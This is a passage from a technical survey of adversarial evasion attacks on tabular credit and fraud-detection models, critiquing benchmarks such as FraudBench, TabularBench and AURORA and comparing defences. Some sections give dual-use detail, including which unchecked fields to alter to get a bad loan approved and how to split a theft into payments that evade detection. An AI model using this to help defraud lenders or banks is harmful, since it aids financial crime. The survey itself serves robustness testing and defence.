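*t* is the decision the attacker wants, *L* is small when the model outputs *t*, ⊙ multiplies the two lists field by field, and λ sets how strongly the attack avoids changes to important fields. The method needs gradients and handles only numerical fields.

In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) tested LowProFool on two medical datasets, with three models for each. It succeeded on 73 to 98 per cent of records. DeepFool, an attack designed for images that seeks the smallest change needed to cross the model's decision boundary, did equally well in five of the six tests and about two percentage points better in the other. The weighting therefore barely reduced LowProFool's success rate.

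### Fields that reviewers check

Cartella and colleagues treated two questions separately: whether a reviewer checks a field, and whether the field matters to the model. Their norm multiplies the change to each field by

$$\alpha h + \beta\big[(1-h)(1-v) + hv\big] ,$$

where *h* is 1 if reviewers check the field and 0 if they don't, and *v* is its importance to the model. The table compares the two sets of weights, using α = β = 0.5 and invented values of *v*. An attack avoids fields with a high weight.

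| Field | *v* | LowProFool | Cartella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, important | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Checked, unimportant | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Unchecked, important | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Unchecked, unimportant | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The methods differ most on important fields that nobody checks. LowProFool avoids changing them, while the other norm favours changing them because a small change there has a large effect on the score.

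Cartella and colleagues tested their version on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them bad risks. An XGBoost model refused any application with a risk score above 0.192, a threshold chosen to favour recall over precision. It correctly refused 82 applications in the test set.

Three standard attacks failed on every application at first because the attack software counted any risk score below 0.5 as a success. It could stop at a score of 0.275, at which the lender would still refuse the application. Once the researchers gave the software the real threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time. For ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes from scores, this meant replacing the loss with max(*p* − τ, 0), where *p* is the risk score and τ the threshold. A tester who keeps the default threshold can mistake the failed attacks for evidence that the model is robust.

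Before the researchers added corrections for data types, the attacks also produced impossible values, and HopSkipJump did so 87 per cent of the time. The next table shows the total number of changes, across all the applications, to fields that reviewers were assumed to check. Every attack in the table succeeded 100 per cent of the time.

| Attack | Ordinary distance | Custom norm | Custom norm, some fields fixed |
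|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The custom norm reduced the number of checked fields that the Boundary attack changed per application from about 7.2 to 2.6. But ZOO changed even fewer with an ordinary distance measure, so the choice of attack mattered more than the norm.

Cartella and colleagues describe the altered applications as less perceptible to humans, but didn't show them to any reviewers. They assumed reviewers would check 10 of the 20 fields, including the loan's purpose and amount, and counted the changes to those 10.

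In one example, changing only the checking-account status lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and got the loan approved. In the dataset's coding, the applicant went from having a balance under 200 Deutschmarks to having no checking account. The researchers call such changes highly imperceptible. That may be true for someone who sees only the form, but a lender that holds the account would know the answer was false.

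Cartella and colleagues also tested a fraud system in live use, which they don't identify. They used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6 per cent. With so few transactions, the true rate could plausibly be between 6 and 27 per cent. They don't report what reviewers decided about the other 38. An attacker with this success rate would make about seven attempts for each acceptance, leaving many failed attempts for investigators to examine.

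### Whether unimportant fields go unnoticed

LowProFool's assumption that reviewers look most at the fields correlated with default has little support. Simonetto and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nobody had compared any of these approaches with human assessments, although manual checks can stop an attack on a system that includes them. What reviewers look at depends on their instructions and screens, which can't be inferred from a field's correlation with default. A strange value can also draw attention to a field that nobody normally reads. For example, a reviewer would probably notice an applicant with 40 pets, even though the number of pets hardly matters to a lender.

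The weighting doesn't reliably protect important fields either. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, the smallest change under LowProFool's norm (with *p* = 2) alters each field $j$ in proportion to $w_j / v_j^2$.

| Field | Model weight *w* | Correlation *v* | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.40 | 3.75 |
| Months at address | 0.1 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| Card balance | 0.8 | 0.25 | 12.8 |

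As intended, the attack changes months at address more than income. But it changes the card balance most, even though the model relies on that field more than any other.

Something similar happened when He and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model for diabetes whose two most important inputs were blood glucose and body mass index. For one patient, LowProFool raised glucose from 86 to 199 and body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1. DeepFool, which is not designed to spare important fields, raised them only to 159.5 and 49.0.

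LowProFool gave a second patient the same two values, so it had probably reached the limits of the data. Clipping inputs to a normal range would reduce changes this extreme. The researchers picked these two patients as illustrations, and a different λ might have produced smaller changes. Even so, the result shows that an attack can use this weighting and still make very conspicuous changes to the most important fields.

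### Four measures of a change

He and colleagues propose four numerical measures of how noticeable a change is, and lower values are better for the attacker.

- Proximity is the distance between the original and changed records, usually L2 or L∞.
- Sparsity is the number of features changed.
- Deviation is a Mahalanobis distance, meant to show how far a record departs from the data distribution.
- Sensitivity divides the change in each numerical field by that field's standard deviation and adds up the results, so changes to narrowly distributed fields count for more.

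Suppose the standard deviation is $200 for payment amounts and 0.25 for the number of cards on an account. Raising the amount by $50 increases sensitivity by 0.25, while adding one card increases it by 4.

Their formula for deviation doesn't quite match its purpose. It is

$$\sqrt{(x'-x)\,V^{-1}(x'-x)^{\mathsf T}} ,$$

where *V* is the covariance matrix of the data. This measures how far the record has moved from the original, not how far it now lies from the average record. A large move between two ordinary payments can get a high value, and a small change to a payment that was already odd gets a low one.

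*TabAttackBench* uses the same formula and calls a record an outlier if the result is above a cut-off designed for distances from the average. With two normally distributed columns, a cut-off meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary records would flag 10 per cent of changes from one ordinary record to another chosen at random. Published outlier rates are therefore only a rough guide to what a bank's anomaly detector would flag.

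### How success changes as the limits tighten

The German Credit results from He and colleagues show the trade-off on loan data. The model is a small neural network, and C&W is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

| Attack | Success | Features changed | L2 distance | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 62.0% | 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 4.4 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 1.14 |
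| PGD | 78.7% | 4.3 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 1.11 |
| DeepFool | 80.7% | 6.0 | 1.13 | 0.47 | 1.09 |

C&W made the smallest changes to the records and succeeded least often, while DeepFool made the largest changes and succeeded most often. Across the datasets, successful examples from C&W, DeepFool and LowProFool generally had higher proximity, deviation and sensitivity than failed ones. Sparsity differed little between the two groups, because the attacks tended to change nearly every numerical field whether or not they succeeded.

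The highest success rates in the table are close to the network's accuracy before the attack, which was 79 per cent, and the other datasets show the same pattern. The strongest attacks probably reversed almost every decision. The network's original mistakes would then have become correct answers and counted as failures, and the successes would include approvals that became refusals.

*TabAttackBench* covers five attacks on 11 datasets, none of them about fraud or credit. On its income data, nearly all the records from FGSM, PGD and BIM (FGSM repeated in small steps) were outliers, compared with 14 to 34 per cent for C&W and 20 to 46 per cent for DeepFool. The benchmark therefore ranks DeepFool as the best compromise between success and concealment. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that, against a neural network, DeepFool's average deviation on similar income data was more than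 three times FGSM's. The two studies used different models and settings, and a few extreme records can raise an average without making most records outliers.

The benchmark also varied the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 1, with numerical columns scaled to run from 0 to 1. For FGSM, BIM and PGD, success most often levelled off at 0.3, which allows a change of up to 30 per cent of a column's range. Tighter budgets usually meant fewer successes. One exception was a transformer model on breast cancer data, where BIM's success rate fell from about 35 per cent to nearly zero at the largest budget. Taking more, smaller steps removed the drop, so the attack's search had failed at the larger budget.

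Combining several measures into one score can hide a conspicuous change. *TabAttackBench* uses a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest value, and on these measures a small value means that a change is hard to notice. An attack that scores 0.02 on one measure and 0.9 on the other three therefore looks well concealed, with a harmonic mean of 0.075, even though the ordinary average is 0.68.

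*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the success rate when changes are too large. It sets a distance threshold *T* for each dataset and penalises only the excess over *T*. A success at 1.5*T* counts as 0.55 and one at 2*T* as 0.1, so if every change is at 1.5*T*, a raw success rate of 90 per cent becomes 49.5 per cent.

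The threshold is generous enough to allow switching every category and also changing every numerical field by an amount equal to its median. Invalid categories can increase the penalty, but the weight never reaches zero, whereas a bank's software would reject such a record. A tester should remove invalid records first and apply a sliding scale only to the rest.

### Staying near the data with a generative model

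An attack can also search only among records that resemble real ones. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* does this with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a short list of numbers *z* and rebuilds the record from it. The attack changes *z* instead of the record's fields:

$$\min_\delta \; \lambda \max\big(f_y(\tilde{x}) - f_{other}(\tilde{x}) + \kappa,\, 0\big) + \|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad \tilde{x} = D(z+\delta) .$$

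*D* is the decoder that rebuilds the record, and $f_y$ and $f_{other}$ are the model's scores for the true class and the other class. The first term reaches zero when $f_{other}$ exceeds $f_y$ by the margin κ, and the second keeps the change to *z* small. Because the decoder has learned which values occur together, it may pair a lower income with a smaller loan without any handwritten rule.

In tests on six datasets and three types of model, this method produced far fewer outliers than attacks that change the fields directly. The paper reports an in-distribution success rate, the share of adversarial examples that are statistically indistinguishable from the original data. Counting only the successes that are not outliers can reverse a ranking of attacks. An attack that fools the model in 95 per cent of attempts drops to zero if every result is an outlier, while one that fools it in 60 per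 cent of attempts drops only to 48 per cent if a fifth of its successes are outliers.

The results depend heavily on how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds records. Even with δ = 0, it might return an instalment of $331 for a loan whose correct instalment is $332.14, or change a field that the applicant can't edit. Such a record could pass an anomaly detector but still fail the lender's validity check.

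To imitate an analyst who has the account open, a test should compare a payment with the customer's own history as well as with the bank's other payments.

### The risk builds up with each attempt

A thief can take a large sum in a few conspicuous payments or in many small ones that each attract less notice. If each payment independently has the same chance *q* of evading detection, the chance that all *n* evade it is $q^n$. When *q* is 90 per cent, this chance is 59 per cent for 5 payments and 12 per cent for 20.

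The table compares three ways of trying to steal $10,000, assuming the thief stops at the first detection. It covers two cases, one in which the bank can no longer recover the earlier payments and one in which the alert leads it to find and recover them all.

| Plan | Chance of evasion each time | Chance that all pass | Average kept if earlier payments are safe | Average kept if one alert recovers everything |
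|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 payments of $2,000 | 90% | 59% | $7,371 | $5,905 |
| 20 payments of $500 | 90% | 12% | $3,953 | $1,216 |
| 20 payments of $500 | 97% | 54% | $7,375 | $5,438 |

Splitting the money into smaller payments helps the thief only if each payment becomes much harder to detect. Here the chance of detecting each payment has to fall from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent for the thief to do as well as before.

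Real attempts aren't independent, and the dependence can make a long run of successes more or less likely. Suppose a detector misses every fraud on half of the accounts and 80 per cent of frauds on the other half. The average miss rate is still 90 per cent, but the chance of 20 successes in a row on a randomly chosen account is 51 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if attempts were independent. If a payment has passed, the thief may have found one of the badly protected accounts.

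The 2020 bank study by Carminati and colleagues suggests that detections cluster by victim. Each victim had roughly 12 frauds, and 85 per cent of frauds evaded the neural network. If detections were independent, the network would have caught at least one fraud for about 86 per cent of victims. It did so for only 44 per cent, although part of the gap probably arises because some victims received fewer frauds than others.

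Repetition can also make each later payment riskier, because every payment adds to the account's recent payment count and total. If the first payment has a 90 per cent chance of evading detection and that chance drops by five percentage points with each further payment, all five payments pass only 32 per cent of the time.

An alert can expose payments that had already passed. An investigator who confirms one fraud can search for others with the same device, delivery address or recipient, even if they used different cards. Each payment may have looked ordinary alone, but it is unusual for 20 cards to be used for deliveries to one address. The confirmed frauds also raise the merchant's recent fraud rate and become training data for the next model. A thief can make the payments harder to link by using a new device and address each time, but this raises the cost of the attack. Kireev and colleagues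 argue that cost can matter more than imperceptibility.

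## How the test procedure changes measured robustness

Besides the model, the attack and the budget, the result of a robustness test depends on how the tester handles invalid records and which fields the tester lets the attack change. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench, which appeared in August 2026, to measure how much these decisions matter.

### Four procedures on one model

The researchers attacked an undefended neural network with CAPGD, the gradient attack described earlier. The attack took ten steps and could change each input by up to 0.1 standard deviations. They trained the network three times, ran every test procedure on the same three copies and averaged the results.

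- The unconstrained attack may change any column and produce any record, valid or not.
- Filtering runs the same attack, then discards the records that break a rule.
- Repair corrects the record after every step. On LCLD it recalculates the instalment, and on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it restores valid categories by keeping only the largest entry in each group of columns.
- Repair with frozen fields also blocks changes to columns the attacker can't control, such as credit bureau records.

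CAPGD, as Simonetto and colleagues designed it, includes rule penalties and repair, so the unconstrained procedure must use a version without them. "CAPGD" results in two papers can therefore come from different attacks.

A prediction flips when the model's decision on the changed record differs from its decision on the original. The feasible-flipped count is the number of flips whose records satisfy every rule. The filtered success rate is

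$$\frac{\text{flips with valid records}}{\text{all flips}} .$$

If an attack flips 200 predictions and 90 of those records are valid, the count is 90 and the rate is 45 per cent.

| Dataset (PR-AUC before attack) | Procedure | PR-AUC | Valid records | Feasible flips | Filtered success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (0.308) | Unconstrained | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 | 0.1% |
| | Filtering | 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 | 100% |
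| | Repair | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 | 73.2% |
| | Repair, frozen fields | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 | 100% |
| IEEE-CIS (0.433) | Unconstrained | 0.075 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| | Filtering | 0.433 | 100% | 0 | – |
| | Repair | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 | 47.4% |
| | Repair, frozen fields | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 | 100% |
| Sparkov (0.626) | Unconstrained | 0.005 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| | Filtering | 0.626 | 100% | 0 | – |
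| | Repair | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 | 100% |
| | Repair, frozen fields | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 | 100% |

A tester who filtered the LCLD results would find about four successful attacks and might call the network safe, but an attack that follows the rules from the start finds more than 2,000 on the same network.

Zeng and colleagues say they compute the filtered PR-AUC scores on the records that pass the filter, but on IEEE-CIS none passed, and the reported 0.433 is exactly the score before the attack. The code probably puts the original record back whenever the changed one is invalid. If so, the filtered score mostly reflects the model's ordinary performance, and a high value shows only that the attack produced few valid records.

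The filtered success rate is also easy to misread. It reaches 100 per cent on IEEE-CIS with frozen fields, where the attack flipped only 13 predictions across all three copies of the network.

### Why freezing fields had opposite effects

Freezing fields raised the feasible count on LCLD from 2,071 to 2,832, even though an attacker with fewer options can't be stronger.

With repair alone, 2,071 feasible flips at a filtered success rate of 73.2 per cent imply about 2,830 flips in total, almost the same as with frozen fields. Freezing therefore raised the number of feasible flips by stopping the attack from breaking rules that the repair step doesn't cover, not by helping it fool the network. For example, recalculating the instalment doesn't fix a record in which the attack has made open accounts exceed total accounts, but freezing the bureau's fields keeps their original, valid values. The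 lower figure of 2,071 reflects a weakness in the search, as in the earlier test with a larger distance limit.

On IEEE-CIS, the same division gives about 198 flips with repair alone, and freezing fields leaves only 4.3. The attack did lose its ability to fool the network here, and PR-AUC recovered from 0.079 to 0.412. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the useful signals in the payment data are mostly in fields the payer can't edit, while the loan model relies on fields that applicants supply. A bank can run the same comparison on its own model to see how much the model depends on information an attacker controls.

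### What a budget of 0.1 allows

The IEEE-CIS result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the budget prevents any category from changing. As in the earlier Visa example, keeping only the largest entry undoes a change of 0.1. Taking ten steps doesn't help, because the published algorithm applies the budget before the repair and measures it from the original record every time. If the code also standardises the category columns, the only exceptions are categories that more than about 96 per cent of records share.

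The attacker in this test therefore can't switch to another device, email domain or card type. In the cost-based experiments by Kireev and colleagues, changing only the device and email domain fooled models on 45 per cent of the IEEE-CIS records they had classified correctly. Those experiments used other models and a different mix of frauds, so the 45 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 4.3 flips. But a result of 4.3 flips isn't evidence that a model withstands changes the test never tried. The loan test has the same gap, because a borrower can state a different loan purpose but the attack can't. A tester could fix this by allowing category changes under a separate limit, such as two per record.

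Repair can also push a record over the budget, as it can in the original CAPGD. Suppose one standard deviation is $8,000 for the loan amount and $250 for the instalment. Cutting a $10,000 loan by the full allowance of 0.1 standard deviations gives $9,200, and the instalment falls from $332.14 to $305.57, a change of 0.106 standard deviations. Simonetto and colleagues don't count such records as successes, but the FraudBench algorithm checks only the prediction and the rules. Exempting calculated fields from the budget would be reasonable, since the excess is small here and an applicant doesn't choose the instalment. But the tester should state the exemption, because procedures with and without it aren't being compared at the same budget.

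The larger problem is that the budget limits distance, regardless of what each change would cost the attacker. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test and leave limits based on money or profit to future work.

### Flips in the wrong direction

The feasible-flipped count includes changes in both directions, as do the success rates that Fursov and colleagues reported for purchase histories. The 2,832 flips on LCLD therefore include approvals that became refusals as well as bad loans that were approved.

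The PR-AUC scores suggest that the wrong direction matters a great deal. If a share π of loans defaults, the lowest possible average precision in a large sample is about

$$\mathrm{AP}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\ln(1-\pi) ,$$

which occurs when the model ranks every defaulter below every good borrower. About a fifth of LCLD loans default, and π = 0.2 gives 0.107. Random guessing would score 0.2. The attacked network's 0.105 is thus about as low as the measure can go.

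Such a complete reversal is hard to explain unless the attack also made good borrowers look risky. A test that altered only the defaulters' applications would almost certainly leave a higher score. PR-AUC is 0.105 under three of the procedures, even though the feasible count ranges from 3.7 to 2,832, because the score had already reached its floor.

PR-AUC can also change when every decision stays the same. On CCFD, which has no written rules, it fell from 0.683 to 0.598 because the attack changed how the model ranked the payments, though it pushed none of them across the decision threshold. The fall is uncertain, because PR-AUC varied by more than this amount between training runs.

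### Which model looks most robust

Zeng and colleagues compared model families using Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores and so works on tree-based models. The table gives PR-AUC under attack for the neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble of different model types.

| Dataset | Procedure | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Unconstrained | 0.651 | **0.774** | 0.728 |
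| | Filtering | 0.651 | **0.774** | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | **0.109** | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| | Filtering | 0.432 | **0.548** | 0.516 |
| LCLD | Unconstrained | 0.121 | **0.179** | 0.139 |
| | Filtering | 0.305 | 0.360 | **0.367** |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.003 | **0.109** | 0.074 |
| | Filtering | 0.625 | **0.678** | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering moves XGBoost from last place to first. Wherever there are rules to enforce, the neural network's filtered scores are all within 0.003 of its scores before the attack. The same is probably true of the other models, in which case the filtered ranking would mainly reflect how well the models perform without an attack. In the unconstrained ranking, models place higher for resisting records that a bank would reject. Neither ranking shows which model family best resists valid attacks. Finding out would require running the repair procedures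 on all three.

The choice of measure can also change how the models rank on robustness. In the unconstrained test on IEEE-CIS, XGBoost had the lowest PR-AUC but the fewest flips, with 109 compared with 192 for the network and 214 for the ensemble.

The choice of attack can also change measured robustness. XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 on CCFD against Square Attack, but only 0.002 against HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump searches for the nearest record with a different decision and doesn't naturally keep its changes within a fixed limit, so it may have made larger changes. Even so, the Square Attack result alone is not enough to call the model robust.

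### The defence comparison

Zeng and colleagues tested defences against attacks that used repair with frozen fields, except on CCFD, where the attack was unconstrained. The figures are again PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
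| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on all three datasets with rules, and the gain was largest on LCLD. There, the adversarially trained network scored 0.316 under attack, slightly above the undefended network's 0.308 without an attack. Training on altered records may have improved the network's ranking of unaltered records, or it may have made the network harder for this attack to search. Testing the network with a different attack would help distinguish these explanations.

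Clipping caps input values that lie too far from the average. It had little chance of working here, because a change of 0.1 standard deviations turns very few ordinary values into extreme ones. It also made results worse on the two payment datasets, perhaps because unusually large values are a sign of fraud and clipping hides them.

The ensemble's 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is slightly worse than random guessing, even with the fields frozen. Freezing fields therefore protected the neural network but not every model trained on the same data. The ensemble scored higher, at 0.063, when Square Attack could change any field. The two tests may have used different attacks, or one search may have missed attacks that exist. Either way, the table is weak evidence for ranking the ensemble against the defended networks.

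### TabularBench and the meaning of "unconstrained"

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) had already compared attacks with and without rules on more than 200 neural networks. Only one of their five datasets, LCLD, is financial. They avoid the direction problem by attacking only the class that matters, which for loans is defaulters the model correctly refuses.

On LCLD, the attack that ignored the rules had no effect on any of the five undefended networks, so TabTransformer still ranked first in accuracy and STG last. But only STG kept most of its accuracy in the CAA results given earlier, so a lender that relied on the first test would have ranked the most robust network last.

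Simonetto and colleagues' unconstrained test in TabularBench counts an invalid record as a failed attack and restores the original, so it resembles filtering in FraudBench. This hides the danger, whereas FraudBench's unconstrained test exaggerates it by counting invalid records as successes. Readers need to know how each test counts invalid records before comparing the results.

Attacking only defaulters can also give misleading results, because a model can score well by refusing more people. One version of TabNet, trained adversarially and with synthetic data from a generator called GOGGLE, kept 100 per cent accuracy under attack by refusing every loan.

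The problem is milder for STG. Adversarial training with synthetic data from another generator, CTGAN, raised its accuracy under attack from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. But the model's published precision and recall imply that it also refused more of all applicants, about 63 per cent instead of 42. A fairer baseline is an STG model trained on the same synthetic data without adversarial training. That model refused about 64 per cent of applicants and was 59.5 per cent accurate under attack. So adversarial training accounts for about 22 of the 28 points gained, and the other 6 came with the extra refusals.

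Scores from TabularBench and FraudBench aren't comparable, even where both use the LCLD dataset. TabularBench's main text lists 28 features and 9 rules for LCLD, while its appendix lists 47 and 10. FraudBench uses 188 columns after encoding. The attack budgets also differ, with one benchmark limiting the total distance and the other limiting the change to each column.

### AURORA's single score

Silva and colleagues reduce a whole evaluation to one number between 0 and 100. Their tool, AURORA, dates from November 2026 and applies the sliding penalty for large changes described in the last section. The score is

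$$100 - \frac{S + M + D}{3} ,$$

where *S* is the success rate of attacks that aim for a chosen class, *M* is the share of predictions that change, and *D* is the relative loss of accuracy, all in per cent. The penalty reduces *S* and *M* but not *D*.

Silva and colleagues tested a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from four inputs, so its scores don't measure the robustness of fraud models, but they do show how the test procedure affects the result. With attacks suited to tabular data, the model scored 65 on average and 13 against the strongest attacks. With the original image attacks, it scored 83 on average and 73 against the strongest. When run without constraints, HopSkipJump changed 81.8 per cent of predictions, but the penalty cut that figure to 0.12 per cent because the altered records were so unrealistic. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who ran only the unsuitable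 attacks could mistake the model for a robust one.

The formula makes that mistake likely. If an attack produces only absurd records, the penalty brings *S* and *M* close to zero, and *D* can subtract at most a third of the points. The score therefore can't fall much below 67, and AURORA labels scores from 61 to 80 "robust".

Including weak attacks in the average also raises the robustness score. The suitable set included ZOO, which changed no predictions. Without ZOO, the score falls from 65 to about 54, and the label drops to "moderately robust". Adding an ineffective attack can't raise the figure for the strongest attacks.

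For most of its attacks, AURORA rounds numbers and restores categories only after the attack has finished. It has no rules that link fields, so it would accept a loan whose instalment doesn't match its other fields. Silva and colleagues list adding such rules and making these repairs at every step as future work.

### What a robustness report should state

Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing PR-AUC before and after the attack, the share of valid records, the feasible-flipped count and the filtered success rate together. That is a sensible minimum, but as their own results show, a reader also needs to know:

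- which rules the test enforced, at what point in the attack, and which fields it froze
- whether the budget applied before or after repair, whether categories could change, and roughly what the changes would cost
- how many records the test attacked, from which class, and at what decision threshold
- how many flips helped the attacker, and how much money they involved
- how many genuine customers the model stops when nobody is attacking it
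- which attacks the tester ran, for how long, and whether a longer search found more

A lender could report most of this in a short statement. For example, the test might cover 1,000 defaulted loans that the model refuses at its live threshold. The strongest of three attacks changes only the loan amount, the purpose and the stated income, which it changes by up to 10 per cent. It gets 240 of the loans, worth $2.6 million in total, approved with valid applications. Doubling the length of the search gets four more approved. With no attack, the model refuses 18 per cent of good borrowers.

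## Defences and what they cost

The lender in the last example found that 240 of 1,000 bad loans could get approved with a few false entries. It can retrain the model on such applications, or it can stop relying on the fields that applicants falsify. Either way, it will probably reject some honest borrowers it would have accepted before.

### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small on records as they are. Adversarial training tries to make the loss small on records as an attacker would leave them:

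$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] .$$

*D* is the data and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is an evasion attack on the current model, so the attack has to run again whenever θ changes. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that training this way takes 8 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary training. Adversarial retraining, a version that needs less computing, generates one batch of altered records, adds it to the data and trains the model again.

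The choice of *S* matters as much as the training. Suppose every bad borrower in a lender's data states an income of $45,000 and every good one $55,000, so the model rejects anyone below $50,000. If *S* lets bad borrowers add $3,000 to their stated income, the cut-off can stay where it is. If they can add $8,000, they reach $53,000, and training has to move the cut-off above that. If they can add $15,000, they reach $60,000, more than the good borrowers state, and the model can no longer use income to separate the two groups.

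If applicants add $8,000, a lender that trains its model to withstand additions of up to $3,000 remains exposed. Training for $15,000 loses a useful input to stop an attack that nobody makes. A training budget too small to switch any category also leaves the lender exposed to category changes.

### Whether unrealistic records are good enough

Realistic altered records are slow to produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that realistic attacks took between 4 and 22,650 times as long per record as attacks that ignored the rules for keeping records realistic. They tested whether training a model on the faster attacks would protect it against the realistic ones. Their tests covered text classifiers, detectors of botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers) and a malware detector, but no credit or payment model.

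The table shows accuracy under a realistic attack, in per cent.

| Task | No defence | Trained on unrealistic records | Trained on realistic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

The botnet data most resembles loan data because its fields obey arithmetic rules, such as total bytes = connections × bytes per connection. Every record from ordinary PGD broke these rules, yet training on those records protected the detector completely. It also did less damage to the detector's ranking of normal traffic than training on realistic records did. On Virut, ROC-AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD records and to 0.72 with realistic ones.

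The malware result suggests that training on records that obey feature rules may not protect a model against realistic attacks. The researchers also trained that detector on records from MoEvA2, the genetic algorithm described earlier, all of which obeyed the stated rules. Accuracy against the realistic attack, which edits program files and checks that they still run, was 75.8 per cent, slightly lower than with no defence. Using 6,000 unrealistic records instead of 1,500 made no difference.

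Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the contrast to the direction of the changes. They measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks push a record the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The average was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks also changed the same feature most, the bytes sent from one port. A bank could make the same comparison with a small set of realistic attacks before deciding whether attacks that take less computation are good enough for training.

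Differences in method may explain part of the contrast. The botnet detector was a neural network trained on new attacks throughout. The malware detector was a random forest that the researchers retrained once, and its PGD records came from a separate neural network. The scores of 100 per cent don't show how much normal traffic the trained detectors flag, since ROC-AUC measures only how well they rank records.

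Later results for finance are mixed. In 2026, adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on FraudBench's loan data, but it helped very little in one of the December 2025 studies discussed below.

### Training through the bank's own calculations

For payments, a realistic training record has to start as a transaction. Melo and colleagues, who developed their method at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, change the raw transaction and then update the aggregates to match:

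1. Compute the model's inputs and train an ordinary LightGBM model.
2. Choose a share of the frauds in the training data, 5 per cent in the final version.
3. Search for the changes to each raw transaction that lower its fraud score most within a cost limit.
4. Update the aggregates, exactly where that is easy and with the estimates described earlier where it isn't.
5. Replace the original frauds with the altered ones and add more trees to the model.
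6. Attack every fraud in the validation data, and return to step 2 unless performance has settled.

The researchers interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost score, with the maximum scores totalling 100. Disguising the network connection scores 3 and disguising the location scores 4. Moving the payment by up to a week scores at most 18, and changing the amount at most 26. A new card number scores 33, or 49 if all the other card details change too. A limit of 30 on the total score rules out a new card, while a limit of 65 allows all the card details to change and leaves 16 points for other changes.

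The best search tested every field at each step and kept the change that lowered the score most. It beat 500 random attempts at nearly every cost limit. Another version looked for the largest fall in score per unit of cost, as the greedy search by Kireev and colleagues does. It mostly did worse than random attempts, perhaps because it considered one randomly chosen field at a time.

The data covered about 34 million online card transactions from a payment network, 1.2 per cent of them fraudulent. The model had about 250 engineered inputs. The researchers trained on ten weeks of data, tuned on the next four and tested on the following six. With no attack, the ordinary model caught 58 per cent of frauds while flagging 1 per cent of genuine payments.

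The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve up to a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, scaled so that a perfect model scores 1. The ordinary model scored 0.42. Adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30 per cent under moderate attacks, and under the strongest attacks the ordinary model was no better than guessing. Adversarial training also lowered the score by 4 to 7 per cent when nobody was attacking.

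Whether the trained model is the better choice depends on how many thieves adapt. The measure is an average over frauds, so if a share *a* of frauds are moderate attacks, the ordinary model loses 30*a* per cent. Even if the trained model lost nothing more under attack, one that loses 7 per cent without attacks would do better only when *a* is above about 23 per cent. For one that loses 4 per cent, the break-even share is 13 per cent. Most thieves probably don't adapt that carefully, so a bank might prefer to keep the trained model in reserve until it sees signs of an attack.

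The test also somewhat favoured the defence, because the attacks on the test data used the same kinds of change and the same cost scale as those in training. Melo and colleagues call their costs illustrative. A model trained with a limit of 30 did best against small attacks, so a bank that overestimates its attackers gives up some protection against ordinary ones.

### Splits that are expensive to cross

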